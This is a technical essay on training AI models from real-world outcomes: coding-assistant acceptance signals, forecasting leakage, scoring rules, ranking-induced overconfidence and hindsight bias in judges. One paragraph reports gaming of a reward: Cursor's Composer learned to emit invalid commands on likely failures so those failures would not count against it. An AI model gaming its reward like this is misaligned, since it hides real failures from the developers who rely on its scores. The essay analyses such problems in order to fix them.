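Coding assistants produce outcomes in enormous numbers. Cursor Tab, a product that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Its maker trains it on whether people accept the suggestions. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

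$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A Bradley-Terry reward could only rank two suggestions; it couldn't show whether either was worth an interruption.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed if the number of requests stayed the same. Developers mostly gained by seeing fewer suggestions they would have rejected.

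But acceptance is a crude measure of a suggestion's quality. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which re-creates this kind of training with open software, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within 10 seconds, even if the user has only stopped to answer the phone. Acceptance also depends on how the editor presents suggestions. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions when the editor stopped repeating suggestions they had ignored, with no change to the model.

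An edit that survives is better evidence than the keypress that accepted it. When Microsoft evaluates models in live trials, it counts how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes. Cursor instead trains its larger assistant, Composer, on users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, edits by the newer model persisted 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The report gives no margin of error for either figure.

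Missing outcomes also caused a problem in Composer's training. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as failures.

A programmer's next edit can be used to grade any number of candidate suggestions, whereas acceptance and survival can be used to grade only the suggestion the programmer saw. *NES* (2025) trained edit-prediction models on about 200,000 samples from recorded editing histories, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1 for suggestions that were neither correct nor similar enough to the real edit.

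Exact matching rejects good edits that differ from the reference, so Microsoft's system uses a language model as a judge. The system gives the judge a reference edit as an example of a desirable response, taken from recorded editing sessions or from data Microsoft built on them. A candidate edit must score at least 0.8 out of 1 and pass checks such as whether the code still compiles. The team tuned the judge's instructions over 24 rounds by comparing its verdicts with records of accepted and dismissed suggestions, which cut wrongly failed suggestions by 8.4% and wrongly passed ones by 1.1%. The team did not select training examples by applying simple rules to recorded outcomes, because those rules admitted weak edits and threw out useful ones.

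Approval by another programmer is a stricter test. *SWE-Edit* (2026) takes 3,500 examples from pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and compares each file before and after the change was made. Training on these examples with GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 56.0% to 68.4% on a test graded by a language model. Approved code can still contain a fault that surfaces months later. By then several people may have edited the same file, which makes it hard to trace the fault to one suggestion.

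### Weather

A thermometer reading is enough to grade every temperature forecast for that place and day, so training needs a judge only when the model gives written advice, such as whether a farmer should harvest early.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on a mix of questions that includes weather. A program uses 72 websites to write questions about the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. It starts with about 2,000 questions a day and keeps 500. At 20:00 a model searches the web and gives a probability for each question. At 20:30 the next day, a resolver retrieves the result. The resolver establishes only what happened and doesn't see the candidates. The program then attaches a reward to the stored forecast and updates the model. If the source has not published a usable result, the program excludes the question from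 scoring.

Three openly available models improved in accuracy and calibration over successive rounds. The questions covered many subjects, so the overall gains don't show how much the models learned about weather.

Counting independent cases matters more here than the volume of data suggests. If $n$ outcomes have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information about an average as

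$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For fifty towns with a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 3.2. Adding more towns would never raise it above 3.3, whereas waiting for different weather would.

### Court decisions

Courts date and publish many of their rulings, so a developer can train a model to predict them much like other public events. Disputes that the parties settle or drop never get a ruling, which means the record leans toward cases that both sides thought worth fighting. Many people who ask for legal advice, however, have a case that will settle.

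Predicting a ruling is also different from judging well. If a judge treats some defendants unfairly, the most accurate predictor will reproduce the unfairness. An appeal offers a second opinion, but only for the cases that someone appeals.

In pre-trial release, the outcome is whether the defendant reoffends, which doesn't depend on the court's opinion, but the court learns it only for people it releases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail here, even when the data include everything the judge knew. One correction gives extra weight to released defendants who resemble the detained ones, which is impossible if judges detain everyone of a certain kind.

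De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using cases on which experts consistently agree to add training data where outcomes are missing. This fills part of the gap, but with judgements made without knowing the outcome. If the experts share a prejudice, the data will include it. The researchers also suggest using the approach to check whether a model trained on selective labels is likely to be unreliable or discriminatory.

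A court could hardly release defendants at random, the way a hospital can order a few extra blood tests, but some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. A lenient judge then releases some people whom a stricter colleague would have detained, and the records of those releases supply some of the missing outcomes.

### Customer service

A company can record whether a customer writes again, asks for a refund or cancels. But most customers say nothing about the reply they received, and they may be satisfied or may have given up.

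Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from users in general chatbot conversations. About 82% contained no explicit feedback on the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. They searched a larger collection for usable feedback, graded 186,000 replies on a four-level scale and trained a reward model on the grades. The grades are a form of hindsight judgement because they are based on what the user wrote next.

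No reply had an alternative to compare it with, so the reward model learns three probabilities for each reply, that its grade is above 1, that it is above 2 and that it is above 3. The reply's reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6.

On a test that includes misleading differences in style, the larger version chose the better answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight existing reward models. On another common test, the larger version scored lower than seven of those eight.

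Users also complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. With the correction, the smaller version of the reward model scored a justified refusal higher 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without it. But its accuracy on ordinary requests that deserved a helpful answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. A service desk has the same problem when it rightly refuses a refund and the customer replies angrily. Training an assistant on that reply alone would teach it to grant refunds it should refuse.

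### Fields that fail the test

A government's decision on whether to join a currency union provides only one case to learn from, even though growth, prices and employment will all be recorded. There is no identical country that decided the other way. A thousand candidate memos on the question would all be graded against the same few years of history, and training on them would reward whichever side the results happened to support. Smaller decisions that many governments make, such as how to set parking charges, offer more to learn from.

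Decisions that prevent harm are hard to grade for a different reason, which is that the record doesn't show what would otherwise have happened. If engineers close 20 worn bridges, one of which would have collapsed, the record shows 20 closures and no collapses. A judge who doesn't consider what would have happened without the closures could mark them all as mistakes, including the one that saved lives. A model trained on those verdicts would learn to keep worn bridges open. Leaving a few open at random would show what happens without a closure, but no responsible authority would do it. Inspecting the closed bridges later can at least show how close each was to failing.

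Some questions cannot be settled by any outcome. If a city must choose between a concert hall and a hospice, it can later count concertgoers and patients and use these counts to grade any forecasts in the advice it received. But two residents who accept every figure may still disagree about which building the city needed more. A language-model judge given the same figures would still pick one, and the resulting preference pair would not show that the choice rested on the judge's values.

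## Public events: hiding the future from the model

A language model's forecast rarely affects the outcome of a public event such as an election, so developers can use one result to grade every forecast of it. There is no equivalent here of the untested patients who distorted the heart data. Developers need a judge only if they also want to grade the reasoning behind a probability.

Developers mostly train models on public events that are already over, because waiting for thousands of new events can take months. The model may already have been exposed to the results of these past events, since they are public.

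### Turning a news archive into questions

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build training data from an archive of English-language news and a chosen date, say 1 October 2024. The pipeline hides every article published after that date and excludes articles without a clear date. It uses the remaining articles to write a yes-or-no question that later news should settle, such as whether a company will complete a takeover by 15 November. The model in training reads only the older articles and gives a probability.

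Separately, a resolver uses later articles to determine whether the takeover happened. In this study, the resolver is another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers never give it the forecasts, and they drop any question it can't settle with high confidence.

Keeping the forecasts from the resolver matters because news reports are often ambiguous. For example, the two companies may have signed a deal that a regulator has yet to approve. A resolver that had just read a persuasive case for "yes" might then decide on "yes", and training would reward persuasion. A resolver that hasn't seen the forecasts still makes mistakes, but it can't make them in favour of a particular candidate.

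Mistakes in resolving questions shift the best answer slightly. If a resolver gets 5% of results wrong at random, it will record events with a 99% chance as having happened only 94% of the time, and the model will learn to answer 94%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites error rates of 1% to 5% for questions resolved with an AI search tool.

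### Leaks through the articles

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through the material a model reads from leakage through its weights, the numbers set during training. The first kind seems easy to prevent because search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 settled questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. They set the filter to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. For 41% of the questions, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figure was 55%.

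Some of the leaks came from routine page updates. For a question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that its owners had kept current through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text leaked nothing, but the list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. The hardest leak to filter was a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025. The absence of a war from the timeline was enough to answer a question about whether there would be one.

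The researchers then gave pages to a language model and asked it to forecast 93 questions from 2025, each of which had at least one page that revealed the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with strongly leaking pages, so nearly all the apparent benefit of search on these questions came from leaks.

Even an unedited page can reveal later events, because today's search engine selects it. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no special connection with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching stored copies of the web with reliable dates. An archive like the one in *Future-as-Label* comes close but relies on publishers' own dates, so an article edited after publication could still contain later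 information. Agencies also revise economic statistics, so a model forecasting as of March 2024 should see the growth figure as it stood that month.

### Leaks through the model's memory

Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, but intend it as guidance for users. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked about a meeting between Biden and Xi that year, it answered that it had no information about one. When the instructions gave its cutoff as November, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit. The release date is a safer limit, because a model with fixed weights can't contain later information.

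Telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions settled before their cutoffs than on later ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. Models trained to reason at length kept a larger gap than the others, 0.097 against 0.067 on the Brier score, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. Reading a model's reasoning therefore can't establish that its forecast made no use of later knowledge.

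Leakage may not explain all of the remaining gap. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models on questions settled after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of them still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. A model has read more about the months just before its cutoff, which legitimately helps it forecast the months just after. Comparing scores before and after a cutoff mixes this advantage with leakage, and Zhang and Stadie prove that more data of the same kind can't separate the two.

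They propose two better tests. One is to look for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff. This suggests leakage, because background knowledge becomes less useful gradually after the cutoff, whereas memorised results stop there. The other is to give the same questions to a second model that can't have seen the results, and check whether the first model does better on older questions than on newer ones by a wider margin than the second model does.

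To check the tests, the researchers planted leaks. They trained two copies of a model on 95 million tokens of text that differed only in whether news-style documents stated the results. For the copy trained on the results, one document about a question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The tests detected the leak in that copy and found none in the other. Among commercial models, the tests found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff of December 2025, but only 60 questions fell before the cutoff. A comparison against other companies' models found no significant jump for GPT-5.5 or three other models, though it could have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11.

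A faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a model's score. If memory moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from its original value to the result, the error shrinks to $1-w$ of its former size and the squared error to $(1-w)^2$. Suppose that, without any memory of the result, a model would give 40% to an event that happened. Its Brier score would be 0.36. A faint memory that moves the forecast halfway to the result, to 70%, cuts the score to 0.09. Perfect recall would cut it to 0, so the faint memory produces three-quarters of the maximum improvement.

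A simpler test leaves out the articles. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which examines models that read central-bank statements, describes giving a model only a date and asking about an outcome it could have learned only from later text. As with the share-price forecasts, a good score means little until compared with the base rate.

Leakage inflates a model's test scores. In training it can do lasting damage, because the winning candidates are those that rely on a memory of the outcome and state it confidently. The model has no such memory of next month's events, but it may still predict them just as confidently.

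### Leaks through the questions

A question's presence in the dataset can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Anyone who knows that the question was settled by 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had been settled early in this way, and at least 10% of another were trivial for a similar reason. Their remedy is to keep only questions whose answer would be known by now whatever the outcome.

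A worse problem is that questions written from later news can give away their answers. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific to have been asked beforehand, and even weak classifiers answered its yes-or-no questions with more than 80% accuracy. *Future-as-Label* avoids this by writing questions from the older articles. Dropping the unresolved questions may bring back a little of the bias, since a takeover that quietly fails probably leaves less evidence than one that succeeds.

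Training can also leak future information through the order of the questions. Once a model has been trained on a question about who won an election, the answer helps it predict the result of an earlier primary. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then practises only short-range forecasts, because it has always just been trained on the previous day's outcomes.

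### Scoring a probability

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is one. If an event has a chance $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. Exaggerating by 20 percentage points raises the average penalty by 0.04, no matter how uncertain the event is.

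The log score, another proper scoring rule, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and all others are negative. A forecast of 99% scores about −0.01 if the event happens and −4.6 if it doesn't, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens would score minus infinity, so programs have to set a limit. *Future-as-Label* keeps every forecast between 0.1% and 99.9%. According to *AlphaBet* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, a log score with such a floor is no longer exactly proper. Suppose that a program scores an outcome given a probability below 0.1% as if it had been given 0.1%. A forecaster who believes the probability of an event is 0.05% then gets a slightly better score by answering 0% if the event doesn't happen, and the same score if it does. Few questions are extreme enough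 for this to matter.

Rewarding a model only for landing on the right side of 50% is not proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% then get the same reward. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that right-or-wrong rewards can worsen a model's calibration even while improving its accuracy, and that adding a Brier term to the reward is one remedy. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and how often the events happened.

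Calibration alone would be a poor target. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't show which cardinals are more likely to be chosen. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others has a worse calibration error but a much more useful forecast.

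The choice of proper rule also affects the result. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes training the same 120-billion-parameter model with five different proper rules as the reward, with the data and amount of training held fixed. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and was best at ranking events by likelihood. The version trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error. In theory all five rules favour the same honest forecast, but a model doesn't reach it in a finite amount of training, and the rules penalise errors differently.

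### Results from past events

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 questions, using the log score as the reward. They used a form of GRPO with four forecasts per question. The training questions took the position of a forecaster between July 2024 and January 2025, and the test questions started in February 2025. These are the results on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus:

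| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 0.250 | −0.693 | Depends on the questions |
| Untrained model | 0.247 | −0.721 | 0.218 |
| Untrained, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | −0.700 | 0.229 |
| Untrained model seven times the size | 0.211 | −0.683 | 0.191 |
| Trained model | 0.179 | −0.574 | 0.104 |

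The 27% improvement in the Brier score is large, but it is measured from a weak baseline. The untrained model was barely better than answering 50% every time, and on the log score it was worse.

Much of the gain could be due to calibration. A Brier score includes a penalty for miscalibration, and an average gap of 0.218 implies a penalty of at least 0.218², or 0.047. Correcting the untrained model's forecasts afterwards, for instance by reading each "90%" as 70%, might therefore have brought its Brier score to about 0.20 without any training. The trained model did better than that, so it probably also improved at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The 0.047 figure is probably too high, because chance alone produces noticeable gaps when 293 questions are split into ten groups. The study didn't compare the trained model with a corrected version of the untrained one, or with a control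 trained on shuffled outcomes.

Leakage is a smaller worry here, though the study can't rule it out. Alibaba released the model, Qwen3, in April 2025, after the period covered by the training questions. The researchers relied on its knowledge cutoff, which is weaker protection than the release date. But Qwen3 scored 0.247 before training, and a model that could recall many of the results would have scored much better.

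The authors also have a commercial interest because they work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the data pipeline. The paper links to the company's platform. They have published the model and the training data, so others can check the result.

### Results from events still to come

FutureWorld stores each forecast and rewards it a day later, which removes most of these doubts about memory. Han and colleagues use the negative Brier score as the reward, or −1 if the model fails to give a valid probability. The model must search the web at least once, so training can also improve its choice of what to look up.

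The researchers trained three models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, for eight days. To measure gains in accuracy and calibration, they gave each day's version the same 500 questions on a single day. They report these gains in graphs, without exact figures. In a separate five-day test, the trained models also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they had not been trained on, and sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

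There was again no control with shuffled outcomes. The answer to a question such as whether Dallas will reach 84 to 85°F is usually "no", so a model could improve its Brier score just by learning to give low probabilities. Scores also improved on other kinds of question, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

Two features of the set-up make the gains harder to interpret. The models could visit prediction markets during their searches, so they may have learned to look up other people's odds, which is useful but won't help with questions nobody is betting on. Also, over five days of observation, an average of 36% of questions had no retrievable result at the scheduled time because the source was late or the event had been postponed or cancelled. Discarding these questions probably wasted useful training data, since some of the results could have appeared a day or two later.

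### Why rankings reward overconfidence

In a 2025 self-play study, Turtel and colleagues used DPO on pairs of forecasts ranked by closeness to the outcome, but discarded how much closer the better forecast was.

Suppose that an event has a true chance of 70%, and that the two candidates are 70% and 90%. In seven cases out of ten the event happens and 90% is closer, so the exaggerated forecast wins 70% of the pairs. By the same reasoning 99% beats 90%, and 100% beats 99%. For events with a chance below half, the ranking favours 0%. The log score gives the opposite verdict:

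| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |

The expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.25, so the forecast that wins most of the comparisons is no better than answering 50%.

This is an instance of a more general result. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that rankings can hide what they call a compromise candidate, a strategy that is seldom the best on any one question but does best overall. They discuss tasks such as research and trip planning, and careful habits such as rechecking one's work, but forecasts also fit the description. If we add a third forecast of 10% to the two above, the order from best to worst is 90%, 70%, 10% if the event happens, and the reverse if it doesn't. The honest forecast of 70% never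 comes first, even though it has the best expected score of the three.

Zhao and colleagues prove that collecting more comparisons can't solve the problem for any training method that uses only rankings. For any such method and any starting model, there is some goal for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies available to the model. The proof assumes unlimited, error-free comparisons. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how far short the model would fall for a typical goal.

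The share of comparisons a forecast wins doesn't show how far it is from the other forecast. The higher forecast wins whenever the event happens, so if the event has a 70% chance, it wins 70% of the time, whether the pair is 70% and 71% or 70% and 99%. In other kinds of comparison, judges' errors can restore the missing information. If judges disagree more often about close pairs, the share of wins shows how large the difference is.

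The study reports how the self-play models' errors were distributed, but no calibration measure that would show whether the models became overconfident. For the DeepSeek model, the share of forecasts within about 22 percentage points of the result rose from 23.2% to 32.8%, while the share more than 71 points away rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. The Phi-4 model shows the same pattern. Both models moved toward the extremes, as the argument predicts, but they gained roughly nine very good forecasts for each additional very bad one. Most likely, both began too cautious, so a push toward confidence helped. The ranking would have kept pushing them in that direction even after they reached the right level.

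Ranking whole models can reward the same gamble. Many questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 American election, and Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who assumed one winner had about an even chance of an outstanding score. A developer who tests many models and keeps the top one may be choosing one that was lucky. Testing over several separate periods makes this less likely.

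### Keeping the size of the difference

The simplest remedy is to train on the scores themselves, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can turn them back into a ranking. With two forecasts, the better one always gets +1 and the other −1, so in the example, 90% would get an average of +0.4. The division has nearly the same effect in larger groups when the forecasts are close together. Subtracting only the average, as *Future-as-Label* does, gives 90% an advantage of +0.13 when the event happens and −0.55 when it doesn't, for an average of −0.08, so training favours the honest forecast. Han and colleagues cite the original GRPO, which includes the division, and their models' calibration improved anyway, so the division may do little harm to a model that starts out badly calibrated.

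A developer who wants to keep DPO can weight each pair by the difference in score. The pairs won by the 90% forecast then have a total weight of 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.18, and those won by the 70% forecast have a total weight of 0.3 × 1.10, or 0.33. The forecast with the better expected score always gets the larger total weight.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest calling a pair of answers a tie unless one is much better, though they warn that this suits only some problems. In forecasting, for example, suppose that a difference of less than 0.5 in the log score counts as a tie, and that the two answers are 70% and 90%. They tie if the event happens, and 70% wins if it doesn't. Training on such pairs can therefore only favour 70%, which is right if the event's chance is 70% but wrong if it is 95%.

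Their most promising remedy is to add a few numerical scores to the rankings. The number of scores needed grows very slowly, as the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Plain forecasts don't require limiting the number of scores, because the formula can easily score every candidate. The remedy is more useful for written advice, where a judge's ranking may be the only feedback on most of the text. For the share-price advisories, for example, a resolver could establish which of the three scenarios occurred, and a proper scoring rule could grade their probabilities. The judge would then compare only the rest of the text.

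## Grading against an outcome without rewarding luck

A scoring rule can grade a probability, but a judge still has to assess the reasons and warnings given with it. Cui and colleagues argue that a judge who knows the outcome "can distinguish sound analysis from lucky guesses". This is sometimes true. If a share fell because of a product recall, a judge who knows about the recall can check whether an advisory warned of one. But people also rate reasoning differently once they know how things turned out, and language models may do the same.

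### How outcomes affect human judges

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment. People read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in victory for either side, or in a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four groups were each told that a different ending was the true one, and a fifth was not told the ending. All five then estimated how likely they would have thought each ending beforehand.

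People gave a higher probability to the ending they had heard, whether or not it was true. They also changed their minds about which facts in the passage mattered, and were largely unaware that the ending had influenced them. The change in which facts seem to matter causes the most trouble for grading. A judge may find an advisory's remarks about weak trading volume perceptive after learning that the share price fell, but irrelevant after learning that it rose.

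The experiment's replication record is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found the bias. The other two, including a preregistered study from 2025, failed to replicate it.

Outcome bias can occur even when the judge knows the exact probabilities. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which students rated medical decisions and gambles. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. In one case, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing.

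This result has held up better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first of the five studies with 692 people instead of 20 and found the effect again. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes one of the medical cases. A doctor goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 1.66 on average when the patient survived and 0.88 when he died. As printed, the operation kills 8% of patients in the version where he survives and 2% in the version where he dies, so people gave the safer decision the lower rating.

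Even after the death, the average rating was close to "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable", so the outcome lowered the rating without reversing the judgement. In a preference pair, however, a bias of 0.78 points can reverse any comparison in which the real difference is smaller than that.

### Language models as judges

Language models show less hindsight bias than one might expect, at least on simple questions. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models 90 short everyday situations and asked how probable a certain development was. In separate calls, Jhang told the models that the development had occurred and asked what they would have predicted from the situation alone. When also told to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly over-corrected, giving lower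 probabilities than they had without knowing the outcome. Dropping the instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 percentage points and those of one Flash setting by 0.9. Both increases are below the 5 points that Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

The situations came from a public dataset, and estimating the chance of an everyday event is much simpler than grading someone's analysis. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues that did find shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines.

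Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested a judge on work closer to real advice. AI systems chose tests and treatments at successive points in 300 patient cases, seeing only the evidence available at each point. A language-model judge that knew the final diagnosis then rated every decision. Its instructions included four rules against hindsight:

- It had to rate each decision on the evidence available at the time.
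- It had to accept any alternative that a clinician could defend.
- It could not penalise a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it.
- It could report moderate or severe potential harm only if there was a credible consequence for the patient, and not merely because it disagreed about the diagnosis.

Despite careful instructions, the judge rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for a panel of clinicians. The clinicians also knew the final diagnosis, so knowledge of the outcome can't by itself explain the gap. The judge may be stricter. Either way, its ratings were a poor substitute for the panel's.

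Other experiments suggest that models don't reliably ignore information when told to. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two older models on decisions such as loan applications, with and without the applicant's race and gender. Seeing these details moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 units on a log-odds scale. When the researchers told it to ignore the details, its answers differed by 4.64 units from those it gave without seeing them. When they asked what it would have decided without knowing the details, the difference was 9.24 units. The instructions reduced the average favouritism between groups, but moved individual answers further from the ones the model gave without the details. Li and colleagues' instruction to ignore recent events also only partly worked on forecasts.

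Longer reasoning seems to help with some biases. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a judge that reasoned before answering was more consistent on all six biases tested. When one answer was padded, for example, the judge's consistency rose from 73.9 to 83.5. But outcome bias was not among the six. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a case closer to outcome bias, in which the judge sees a score from an earlier evaluation. That score shifted the new one, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the shift in the model and task used for that test.

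### How much one outcome can show

A judge free of all these biases would still have to deal with luck. Suppose one adviser's advice succeeds 60% of the time and another's 40%, and the judge sees one case from each. The better adviser succeeds while the other fails in 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of comparisons. The reverse happens in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. In the remaining 48%, both succeed or both fail, so neither wins. The worse adviser wins 31% of the comparisons that have a winner.

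With 25 cases each, the better adviser has on average five more successes. The standard deviation of that difference is

$$\sqrt{25 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 + 25 \times 0.4 \times 0.6} = 3.46$$

By the normal approximation, the better adviser leads about 92% of the time. If the advisers are closer in skill, reaching the same 92% takes far more cases:

| Success rates | Better one wins on a single case | Worse one wins | Neither | Cases each for a 92% chance of a lead |
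|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 36% | 16% | 48% | 25 |
| 55% and 45% | 30% | 20% | 50% | About 100 |
| 52% and 48% | 27% | 23% | 50% | About 650 |

In preference training, each pair of answers concerns a different chart or patient, so there are no named advisers to follow over 25 cases. The preference model has to detect that answers with a certain feature, such as stating what would prove them wrong, win more often than they lose. If only one of the two answers has that feature in just one pair out of 20, detecting a 60–40 difference takes about 500 pairs, and detecting a 52–48 difference takes about 13,000. Cui and colleagues had 1,395 training windows.

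Comparing candidates on the same case removes some of the luck, because neither gets an easier case. But the outcome can still favour the worse candidate. If one advisory predicts a rise, the other predicts a fall, and the true chance of a rise is 60%, the outcome will favour the worse call 40% of the time.

Luck of this kind averages out over enough independent pairs, but a bias in the judge doesn't. If a judge always finds the actual outcome obvious and marks down cautious advice, training on more pairs only strengthens the model's tendency to avoid such advice. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) adds that outcomes directly measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker had enough information to learn the true probabilities.

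### A grading procedure

The judge needs the input as it stood when the model answered, because accounts written later tend to reveal the outcome. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compares case texts based on discharge summaries with texts rebuilt from triage records and earlier history for the same admissions. Language models identified the diagnosis much more easily from the discharge-based texts. The difference is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since those texts could also be fuller in legitimate ways. A judge who read the discharge version might think an adviser had missed something obvious.

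To reconstruct what doctors knew at the time, Chen and colleagues split each hospital record into dated events. Where a date was uncertain, they released the event on the latest plausible day. Their systems therefore sometimes lacked evidence that the doctors had, but this is a safer error than giving them information from the future.

The rubric should give separate marks for the claim, the reasons and the handling of risk. The share-price advisories for the $157 to $176 chart show why. The price fell 2.7% over the following week and was down 4.3% at its lowest. The trained student predicted the right direction, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 got it wrong, giving a sell-off only a 10% chance. But Claude's estimate of the largest fall was closer. A single verdict would not record that each advisory was better in one respect.

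Marking the result and the decision separately also lets a grader catch a poor decision when the result is correct. Chen and colleagues reran some of their systems with the complete record, including test results from later in the stay. The share of interim decisions that named the correct final diagnosis rose from 87.4% to 90.9%. A grader who checked only the diagnosis would have preferred these decisions, even though the share that the judge considered defensible on the evidence available at the time fell from 69.7% to 41.9%.

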